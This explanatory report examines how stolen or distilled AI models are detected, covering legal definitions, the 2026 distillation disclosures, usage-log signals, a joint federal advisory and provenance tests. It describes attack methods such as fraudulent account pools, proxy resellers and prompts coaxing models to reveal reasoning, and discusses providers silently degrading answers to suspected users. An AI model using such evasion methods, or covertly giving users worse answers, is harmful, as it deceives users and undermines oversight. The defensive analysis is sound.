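# How governments can detect stolen and illicitly copied AI models

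## What counts as a stolen or copied model

People with no right to an AI model can obtain it, or much of what it can do, in three ways. They can take the file that holds the model. They can ask it huge numbers of questions and train a second model on the answers. Or they can download a published model, rework it, and release the result in breach of the licence or without saying where it came from. Politicians and companies tend to call all of this "model theft", but the acts differ considerably in what the copier obtains and what evidence remains, and a method that detects one may be useless against another.

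The US government began to address the issue seriously in April 2026. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill against the copying of American models. The next day, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released NSTM-4, a memorandum on foreign copying campaigns (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). Both texts and most of the debate since then concern the second way of copying.

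### Weights, training and distillation

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. To run the model, a computer uses these fixed numbers to do arithmetic on text. Anyone with the file of weights and enough chips can therefore run the model, or train it further to change how it behaves. Helen Toner, who heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, estimated in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the file for a leading model runs to several terabytes. That much data would fit on one large hard disk, and she thinks getting it out of a company's network is hard but possible.

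*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text that includes much of the public internet. Post-training then refines the model, mainly by two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts hard problems and is rewarded when its solution passes a check, which makes the strategies that worked more likely. Each phase helps the other, because a model that has seen better solutions can solve more of the hard problems, and its own solutions can be used to pre-train the next model.

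Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Google researchers developed it in 2015 to compress a large model into a smaller one, and companies still routinely do this with their own models; Toner gives Google's Gemini Flash series as an example. With today's language models, it mostly means training on text generated by a stronger model. According to CNAS, the teacher can write new practice material, produce step-by-step reasoning for the student to imitate, remove errors from a dataset, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The last two uses matter for detection because a teacher that only filters or grades may not write any of the text the student is trained on.

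Someone who steals a model's weights gets nearly everything the company paid for. The thief has the model's abilities without needing what Toner lists as a world-class team, months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The company also loses control, because it can close a customer's account but cannot recall stolen weights, and whoever holds them can train the safeguards away. Copying a model's outputs to train another model does less damage, since the company keeps its model and its secrets and loses only part of its lead. US authorities put the cost to American laboratories at billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, though any such figure rests on a guess about how many users of the cheaper copy would have paid for the original. The Frontier Model Forum's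 *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) centres its case on safety, because a student model can pick up the teacher's skills without its safety measures.

### The three routes

**Weight theft** is taking a copy of a model's weights without permission. The thief gets an exact copy of the model. Most of the evidence is in the victim's own systems, in records of who logged in, which program read the file, and how much data was copied out. The matching weights are also evidence, but an investigator can compare them only with access to the suspect model. A thief who wants to offer the model to many users also has to run it on a great many chips.

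**Adversarial distillation** is distillation at scale through access that the teacher's provider has forbidden, for instance with false accounts. The copier never obtains the teacher's weights. He collects a large number of questions and the teacher's answers, and uses them to train his own model. Toner argues that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development, but that it works only as part of a larger training pipeline and cannot "steal" a model wholesale. The student's developer still needs a base model, chips, and skilled staff. How much the answers help is disputed. The most informative evidence is the provider's record of who asked what. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counted over 16 million such exchanges from three Chinese firms. The way the student writes and reasons may also provide weaker evidence.

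**Unlicensed derivation** is building a model from another model's published weights in breach of the licence or without acknowledging the source. The copier holds a modified version of the original weights, as a thief would, but did not need to break in or open a false account because anyone may download the originals. Access logs therefore prove very little, and the evidence has to come from the finished model, whose weights or behaviour may still resemble the original's.

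A model can derive from more than one other model, and in different ways. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with a second OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The resulting model derives from Qwen through its weights and from o1 through its training data. A test that correctly identified Qwen as its source would miss the connection to OpenAI. Reuters found the researchers' paper while reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents, and The Straits Times carried its report as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

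### Where the definitions of adversarial distillation part

Definitions of adversarial distillation differ on what separates it from ordinary distillation.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information about copying, treats distillation as authorised when it happens within a company or uses an open model under a permissive licence. Adversarial distillation "often involves covert or indirect access" and often breaches the developer's terms. Both features are only typical, so they don't define the boundary between the two.

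CNAS sets three conditions: capabilities must be extracted at scale, the extraction must go through unauthorised access to US systems or their supporting infrastructure, and its purpose must be to develop models for a foreign adversary or for entities under that adversary's jurisdiction or direction. The House Select Committee on China has proposed a narrower definition, which CNAS characterises as a list of specific access violations.

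The fourth definition is the only one drafted as law. It stands in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), known by its number, H.R. 8283. A "model extraction attack" there is the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model, where the querying does at least one of the following:

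- it gets around technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls;
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- it violates terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train another model.

Training that complies with the owner's terms is exempt. The bill sets no minimum scale, but an agency may infer the purpose of the queries from circumstances that include their volume.

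Three cases bring out the differences.

| Definition | University trains on answers it paid for | Firm trains on logs bought from lawful users | Firm trains on an openly licensed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Unclear | Arguably covered | Not covered |
| CNAS | Only if large, unauthorised and for a foreign adversary | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Select Committee, as CNAS summarises it | Only if it broke a listed access rule | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
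| H.R. 8283 | Covered if the terms forbid such training | Doubtful | Not covered |

The first case is a university that distils a commercial model. Toner told the Senate that academics commonly do this, and that most people regard it as legitimate as long as the result does not compete with the provider's product. Alpaca, one of the earliest distilled language models, came from Stanford. A small academic project would not meet the CNAS definition because of its scale. It would still count under H.R. 8283, because the third condition requires only a breach of terms that specifically forbid training on outputs. A US university would then have carried out an "attack" but face no consequences under the bill, whose penalties apply to foreign "entities of concern". A Canadian or Swiss university could be penalised, because that category includes any foreign person who attempts a model extraction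 attack, wherever that person is, as well as companies from China and Russia. CNAS summarises the category as entities linked to a country of concern, but the bill as introduced defines it more broadly.

The purchased logs are the hardest case to classify. Suppose ten thousand programmers use a model lawfully at work and then sell their saved conversations to a firm that trains on them. The firm has sent no queries and used no credentials. H.R. 8283 ties each of its conditions to "such querying", and the programmers were querying the model for help with their code. The sale may have broken their contracts, but the bill's test is whether the querying did. CNAS's wording, which depends on unauthorised access, has the same gap. Only the Frontier Model Forum's phrase about indirect access plausibly covers the buyer. This is also the hardest case to investigate, since the provider's records show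 only ordinary customers.

Training on an openly licensed model is mostly a simple case legally, because H.R. 8283 protects only closed models and the Forum counts permissively licensed distillation as authorised. The case is harder if the licensed model was itself distilled from another. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's models. A firm that does so in good faith may produce a model with traces of an American model it never queried, and any test for such traces could flag it.

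The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that H.R. 8283 defines extraction too broadly because it relies so heavily on terms of service. The objection is a good one, because companies write those terms and can rewrite them, and under the third condition a rewrite would change who counts as an attacker under federal law. The sponsor had already offered the bill again in June, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), keeping the definition and mainly changing the lead agency from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In October, members of both parties proposed a separate bill for federal guidance on distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). H.R. 8283 had still not passed in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation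 in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to adopt it.

### Which laws the copier breaks

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove. OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without permission. Toner reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each judged that the campaigns they detected breached their terms. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who bought another person's logs may not have. A customer who used a false name is also hard to sue.

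Trade-secret law fits weight theft well, since a company guards its weights, they are valuable because nobody else has them, and the thief obtains them by improper means. Prosecutors have some experience with related cases. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, who had taken large volumes of confidential material while working at Google, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Much of the material concerned Google's chips. Toner's other examples are a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal communications and the seizure of four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data. She does not report that a frontier model's weights were taken in any of these cases.

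Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that distillation fits trade-secret law badly, because the owner of a secret must make reasonable efforts to keep it and a commercial model gives its answers to anyone with an account. The nearest precedent he finds is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass scraping of insurance quotes, but that case also involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. He concedes that the trade-secret analysis would change if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but says there is no evidence that they have. He also rules out copyright, since an AI system cannot be an author, and patents, since distillation does not by itself copy a patented method.

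That conclusion may be premature, because CNAS maintains that crafted prompts can still trick American models into revealing their chains of thought. Anthropic has described prompts that asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. A trade-secret claim could depend on whether text obtained this way is the hidden reasoning or a new reconstruction, which is a question of fact. Toner also leaves open the possibility that distillation counts as acquiring a secret by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a rival's training data.

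Whether copying a model is a computer crime depends on how the copier got access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that users violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, and that an improper motive for viewing permitted information is not enough. An ordinary breach of terms is therefore generally not a crime under the Act by itself. Sokhansanj thinks it might be a crime for people to return under false names or with other people's credentials after a provider bans their account. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials to get records from a public website. CNAS also points to wire fraud, and possibly money laundering for those who sell the accounts. The Center for Data Innovation doubts that existing computer-fraud and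 trade-secret law is adequate against state-affiliated extraction on an industrial scale.

Export control is the newest and least settled label. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June 2026, and Bloomberg saw a copy. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its central sentence, which said that until further notice Anthropic needed an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of its Mythos or Fable models to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". Anthropic said it could not separate out foreign users at short notice, and it switched both models off for everyone. The company believed a way around Fable's safeguards had prompted the order, so copying does not seem to have been the issue.

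The legal theory still matters for copying. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was new for Commerce to treat a model itself as a controlled item and to treat giving someone access to the model as an export. Ten days earlier, CNAS had written that the responsible bureau did not consider answering requests over the internet to be covered by its controls. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review and was not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

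The order did not last. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether in a further letter, which Reuters saw; neither model now needs an export licence, as The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. In November Commerce also formally rescinded the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which had covered model weights but which it had long since stopped enforcing, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Nobody has settled the question, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, of whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. If it does, a provider whose controlled model was the target of a distillation campaign from abroad would be both the victim and the exporter.

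### The quarrel over the word "theft"

The companies argue that a competitor who distils their models benefits from their spending without sharing in it. Anthropic stresses that rivals can acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. OpenAI speaks of free-riding, and Google calls the practice "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft". Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* collects all three statements. The Select Committee on China went further and wanted the Commerce Department to treat model extraction as industrial espionage, with cases referred to the Justice Department, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The White House has been a little more careful. Its technology director, Michael Kratsios, praised legitimate distillation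 and condemned the covert, industrial kind in a single post, which Johnson (2026) quotes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*.

Chinese officials responded in July 2026, at a meeting in Chengdu with the US Commerce Department. They defended distillation as a standard technique of AI development and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they promised nothing concrete, a US official told Reuters. They are right that distillation is standard. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, said under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. But this defence doesn't address the complaint of the American companies, which openly distil models themselves and object to the use of false accounts and the scale of the distillation. Chinese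 developers seem to see the difference. According to one person familiar with the talks, some have asked their own regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

Another reply is that American companies built their own models on other people's work. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and OpenAI faces a dozen consolidated copyright cases in New York. Anthropic has argued that training on copyrighted text is fair use because it analyses statistical relationships between words and has no expressive purpose. A distiller could make nearly the same argument about training on Claude's answers. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese firms' conduct differed from their own and got no reply before it published. Sokhansanj argues that letting the leading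 laboratories learn from everyone, while giving them broad rights to stop anyone learning from their models, would concentrate the industry further.

This is a strong argument against any property right in a model's answers. It is a much weaker defense for someone who opened twenty thousand accounts under false names, because one company's piracy does not entitle another to commit fraud. "Theft" is the right word for taking weights, but for distillation the better-supported charge is deceptive access. To prove theft, an investigator must show that something secret left the company. Proving deceptive access requires showing who was behind the accounts and that they knew the provider had barred them.

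### Why detection falls partly to governments

No single company can see a whole copying campaign, because a copier can spread requests across OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's. Amazon also promises its customers that it will not pass their prompts or the answers to the companies that made the models. Routing services, which forward requests to many providers through one connection, can replace the customer's credentials with their own, and grey-market resellers known as transfer stations deliberately hide the customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information, but CNAS finds that doubts about antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about their customers, slow this exchange. Governments can resolve those doubts. Only the companies hold detailed records of use, but governments have intelligence services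 that may know who is behind an anonymous account, and police and diplomats who can pursue resellers in Hong Kong or Singapore.

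## Usage records held by AI companies and intermediaries

Anyone who distils a closed model has to send it questions, often millions of them, and whoever runs the model can keep a record of every one. These records are almost the only evidence of distillation while the copying is still going on. A provider that reads them in time can close accounts or change its model's answers before the model trained on them is released. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign by the Chinese firm MiniMax that Anthropic detected before MiniMax released the model it was training.

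### Four kinds of signal

CNAS groups the signals a provider can see into prompt, identity, network and behaviour signals, all of which honest customers can also produce.

Prompt signals are signs in the requests themselves that a customer is collecting training material in bulk. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operators linked to Alibaba who put the same fixed instruction into every request, telling Claude to set out its reasoning before it answered. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek's requests included tasks in which Claude graded answers against a rubric for a student model's reinforcement learning. A teacher model that only grades may leave none of its own text in the student model, so the provider's log could be the only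 evidence of this use. But both patterns also occur in legitimate use. Almost every business that builds a product on Claude attaches a fixed instruction to every request, and an exam board that marks essays by machine would send thousands of rubrics.

Anthropic gave an approximation of one suspicious prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". A single prompt like this would look ordinary, but Anthropic noticed it because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

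Identity signals are details about who is sending requests: the name and email address on the account, its age, the payment card, and the API key. Programs send requests through an API rather than a chat window, and the key is a secret code that identifies the customer's program. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, but so do the accounts of forty engineers whose employer pays for them all with one card. A distiller can also use a stolen key to look like a genuine customer. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who ran hacking operations for about three weeks with an AI key stolen from a company.

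Network signals show where a request comes from, for example whether the internet address belongs to a home or an office and whether it matches the country on the account. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so distillers there connect through other countries. In one operation, Moonshot's accounts were mostly in Singapore and Japan, according to Infobae. But many honest customers are in those countries too, and an employee on a business trip who connects through the company's private network will seem to be in the wrong place.

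Other signals appear in how accounts behave over time. Anthropic saw DeepSeek's accounts send identical patterns of traffic in coordinated bursts, and interpreted this as load balancing (spreading work across accounts so that none hits its limit). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Legitimate customers can also behave in these ways. Keen programmers switch to a new model on the day it comes out, and some companies run software tests that send requests all night without a pause.

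### What the companies disclosed in 2026

Three American companies publicly reported suspected distillation campaigns in February 2026: Google and OpenAI on 12 February and Anthropic on 23 February. Their evidence is observational. Each company searched its own records and reported the campaigns it believed it had found, but did not publish the records. No independent body has examined those records and published its findings.

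Anthropic gave the most detail. It counted over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it linked each campaign to its firm with high confidence by comparing internet addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (technical details sent with each request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic used metadata to trace DeepSeek's campaign to particular researchers there, and matched metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the firm's published product plans.

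A match between metadata and named employees is good evidence that those employees were using Claude, and it's hard to think of an innocent explanation when Anthropic doesn't sell to their country. It is weaker evidence for the totals, because Anthropic did not say how many of the 24,000 accounts it tied to staff directly and how many it added because they behaved alike. The second number could be large, since Anthropic says one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic published neither the method for separating these requests nor an error rate. It also withheld the addresses, the names of the partner companies and the dates of the campaigns, although it passed technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used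 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said only that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months.

Google described a single campaign of over 100,000 prompts, which it said were meant to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning ability in languages other than English. It identified the campaign by prompt signals, which reveal the purpose of the requests but not the sender. CNAS is inconsistent about whether Google blamed anyone. It says in one place that Google identified no particular actors and in another that all three companies traced campaigns to particular Chinese entities. The first statement fits the description of the campaign that Computer Weekly quotes.

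OpenAI named DeepSeek in a letter to the House Select Committee on China and said that Chinese firms reached its models through third-party routers and networks of unauthorised resellers. It also said the firms had moved from mainly extracting reasoning to combining the generation of training data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning in one pipeline. The passages that Computer Weekly reproduces do not include the number of accounts or exchanges, or an explanation of how OpenAI tied the traffic to DeepSeek, so this is the hardest of the three reports to assess.

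The accused firms have done little to help. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba gave no comment to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times after Anthropic accused it in June. The newspaper turned instead to Tian Feng, a former head of research at the AI firm SenseTime. According to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian called the allegations a product of anxiety about losing technological dominance and pointed out that the whole industry distils. Anthropic does have an interest here. It has long supported export controls on chips, and its February post argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. An interested party's evidence can still be correct, though, and an argument about motive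 gives no other explanation for the traffic. (SenseTime was among the seven Chinese firms that Anthropic went on to accuse in September.)

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges with the distillers came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of its R1 model, and concludes that the total, even divided among the three firms, was larger by orders of magnitude. An equal third would be 8 to 21 times as large, but the firms' shares were far from equal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would hold between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 fine-tuning dataset alone. The February figures are strong evidence that MiniMax copied on a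 large scale, but fairly modest evidence about DeepSeek.

Later figures are much larger. Lawfare reports that in a June letter to lawmakers, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September, according to Infobae, it attributed 151 million to Alibaba for May to July, over 23 million to Moonshot for the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek for fourteen days of July. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The increase since February may mean that copying grew, that Anthropic got better at finding it, or that Anthropic began to count other things. There is some sign of the last, because part of the September total consists of requests that Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers typed and the firms quietly passed on to Claude.

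### Why a single account rarely gives a campaign away

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Spread over two months, that is about eleven a day, which a person who uses Claude at work could easily exceed in a morning. The same calculation works for the other campaigns for which Anthropic gave both numbers.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
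|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 over weeks or months |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | about 1,150, or 26 a day |
| Moonshot, ten days | about 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56, or 6 a day |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800, or 280 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 that day |

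Anthropic says that Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the February disclosure came from "hundreds" of accounts, an average of between 3,400 and 34,000 each, though individual accounts could have made many more. A simple cap on daily use might have caught some of those accounts, along with Zhipu's accounts and Alibaba's on its busiest day. It would have missed Moonshot's later operation, which made six requests a day per account.

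So the provider has to find the connection between accounts. In outline, it first groups accounts that share something unrelated honest customers would be unlikely to share, such as a payment card or an unusual technical setting. It then checks whether those accounts send similar prompts at coordinated times. Finally, it treats the group as one customer, so that 24,000 unremarkable accounts become a single customer with 16 million requests about coding and tool use. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but it hasn't explained how they work.

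Combining signals can greatly reduce the number of innocent accounts that a provider flags. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has ten million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers. Its test catches every distiller but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent accounts. It will therefore flag the 24,000 distillers and nearly 100,000 innocent accounts, so four out of five flagged accounts are innocent. If the provider also requires a second, unrelated and equally accurate signal, only about 1,000 innocent accounts are still flagged, and 96 per cent of flagged accounts belong to distillers. In practice the signals are related, so the improvement would be smaller. For example, a start-up might have one harmless reason to run jobs overnight, pay with one card and attach the same instruction to every request, and it would set off three signals at once.

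The customers whose requests Moonshot passed on are even harder to identify. They were real people who thought they were talking to Kimi, Moonshot's own model, and Infobae reports that Moonshot showed them Claude's answers. Their prompts would be as varied as anyone's, so prompt and behavioural signals are of little use. That leaves identity and network signals, which an intermediary is best able to disguise.

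### What each link in the chain sees

A request may pass through several companies before it reaches a model, and each sees different information about it. CNAS has mapped this chain in the most detail.

A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI is at one end, with a nearly complete view of all four kinds of signal for requests that arrive at its own service. It also has good reason to act on them, since it would lose more money to a stronger rival than it earns in fees from the distillers. Its reasons to report what it finds are more mixed. Publicity helps a company that wants new laws, but copiers also learn what gave them away, and customers learn that the defences failed for a while.

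Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to other companies' models through their clouds. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, which can see everything, while Anthropic may see little or nothing. Amazon promises to keep prompts and answers from the models' makers, and customers have good reasons to want this. A bank won't put its clients' affairs into a model if the model's maker can read them, and a software company may not want to show its code to an AI company that also sells software. But the promise protects distillers equally well. CNAS adds that privacy commitments may limit how a cloud provider can use the signals even internally, and that the people who would have to build a case often work in separate security, safety and sales teams. Its sources include Google's documentation on zero data retention. When a customer has such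 an arrangement, there is no archive of prompts to search afterwards.

Cloud providers also have less to lose. They earn money whichever model is ahead, and those that offer American models also offer open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Some contracts don't make clear whether the developer or the cloud provider is responsible for stopping a campaign. Anthropic says the proxy networks spread their traffic across its own service and third-party clouds, but it doesn't say how much of the 16 million came through the clouds.

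Routing services such as OpenRouter and Eden AI are legitimate businesses that pass customers' requests to AI providers. The provider may see only the routing service's credentials and internet address. The routing service holds the one record that could link each request to a customer, but it has no duty to hand that record over, and it earns more when customers send more requests. OpenRouter offers a setting that restricts requests to models whose makers permit distillation, but customers have to switch it on, so it only restricts those who choose to use it.

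A distiller can also run free routing software, such as LiteLLM, on his own machines. The software doesn't hide anything by itself, but no outside company holds the connecting record, so an investigator can't request it from one.

Transfer stations have the most reason to hide their records from the AI provider, because their customers are mostly people in China whom the provider has barred and who pay the stations not to tell it. CNAS reports that one seller of access to Claude has completed over 50,000 transactions on Chinese shopping platforms. Another service, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses and claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. A station that forwards requests can in principle read the prompts and see who sent them, whereas one that only sells credentials may know very little.

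Still, a transfer station cannot hide prompts from the company that runs the model, since the model has to process them to answer. Outsiders can also find traces of the trade without usage records. CNAS scanned the internet for two Chinese programs that many transfer stations run on, and found disproportionately many installations in Hong Kong and Singapore. Such a scan can locate servers, but it cannot show whether a reseller serves distillers or students. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. The case did not involve distillation, since the customers wanted to make sexual deepfakes, but it suggests that a cloud company can identify the people behind such a service when it has a motive.

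### The September advisory and the cost of its advice

The US government's advice to providers is in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued this joint advisory in September, and besides accusing six Chinese firms it tells American companies what to look for. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the indicators:

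- use around the clock, with no idle periods and none of the variation of a human day;
- an unusual ratio between use under subscriptions and use through the API;
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once;
- coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts;
- sudden changes in the metadata that identifies a user.

Several of these indicators target firms that save money by sharing subscriptions. A premium subscription has a flat fee because the company expects one person to use it, but the agencies say that Chinese firms buy subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. The provider can spot a personal plan with a whole company's traffic using only its own billing records. Coordination between accounts is the strongest indicator, as the arithmetic shows. Round-the-clock use is probably the weakest, because honest customers now leave coding agents running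 overnight.

The agencies also recommend stricter identity checks. They want companies to share internet addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns, so that a campaign can be detected even when its activity on each platform looks harmless. Legal uncertainty hinders some of this sharing.

Their other advice is to spoil the goods. If a provider suspects distillation, it can vary its answers, limit the depth of the reasoning, reach the correct answer by different routes or make the style inconsistent. It can also send suspected operators to a less capable model without telling them. Once it has confirmed that distillation is taking place, it can alter the answers themselves, again without notice. Another option is differential privacy, a technique that adds controlled random noise to a model's outputs so that a copier learns less from them. (Marks hidden in the outputs so that someone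 can recognise them later are a separate matter.)

These measures differ considerably in how much they harm honest users who are wrongly targeted. A user who receives a correct answer by an unusual route loses nothing, but one whom the provider silently moves to a weaker model gets worse answers to hard questions and has no way of knowing. In the invented example above, nearly 100,000 innocent people would be in that position if the provider acted on a single signal. Adding noise also makes answers less accurate, and it affects every user if the provider applies it to everyone. The agencies acknowledge this and suggest combining differential privacy with rate limits and monitoring. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that will not worsen the experience of legitimate customers, but it has not published any measurement of whether they succeed.

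Secretly weakening a model's answers can also harm legitimate users. NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese firms run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to notice when a provider has tampered with its answers. Ordinary customers have no such frameworks, so if they received weakened chemistry answers, they would conclude that the model is bad at chemistry. Safety researchers, like distillers, send large batches of repetitive prompts, so they might unknowingly test a deliberately weakened model. The agencies therefore want providers to tell researchers and outside evaluators when they make such changes. Closing an account is more honest, because the customer finds out and can complain. But the distiller also finds out, and in Anthropic's experience a new account soon replaces the old one.

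### What the records cannot show

Every published total is a minimum, because a company can count only the campaigns it noticed. No one knows how much higher the true figure is, and the two official accounts from September don't quite agree even about what happened at Anthropic. The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, and Infobae links Fable to a different firm, Zhipu, which tried it and gave up. The agencies may have a source that Anthropic lacks, Anthropic may have left the case out of a selection of notable examples, or one of them may be mistaken.

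Copying is harder to detect when a laboratory buys a model's outputs second-hand. Chinese laboratories also bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). If the seller is a transfer station, the provider may recognise the station's accounts. If lawful users sell their own saved conversations, the provider's log shows only ordinary use, and governments could discover the copying only through the seller, the buyer or a payment between them.

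Usage logs also cannot show what happened to the answers after they were delivered. Klein told Fox News that the Chinese firms' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that Anthropic could not quantify them precisely. Anthropic directly observed the firms collecting answers on a large scale, and it has some indirect evidence of their purpose. MiniMax's traffic matched its product schedule, and a request for a grade against a rubric makes little sense unless someone intends to use the grade. In September Anthropic went further and said that Alibaba had trained three versions of its Qwen model on Claude's reasoning. It may have learned this from the requests, since Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal training systems, and an engineer who asks for help with a training program usually has to show the program. But Anthropic has not published such requests.

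That use of Claude as an office tool also makes the totals harder to interpret. The agencies report that MiniMax's programmers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for everyday software development. An engineer in Shanghai who uses Claude to fix a program breaks Anthropic's rules on access, but he is not distilling unless his employer saves the answer and trains on it. Similarly, Moonshot deceived customers when it passed their requests to Claude and showed them the answers under Kimi's name, but this was distillation only if Moonshot also kept the answers for training. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba may include a good deal of ordinary office work.

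Even proof that the developer trained on the answers would not show how much they helped. CNAS explains that measuring this directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require inputs that only the Chinese developer and several American companies have. Examining the finished model for signs of its origin is cheaper.

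## Tests of whether one model was built from another's weights

A model built from another's weights usually still resembles it in both its weights and its answers, because further training changes billions of weights but tends to move each only slightly. A provenance test uses these similarities to decide whether a suspect model descends from a given source model. It can reveal unlicensed derivation and also weight theft, since a thief has the same weights. It is of little use against distillation, which copies no weights.

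### How a test reaches a verdict

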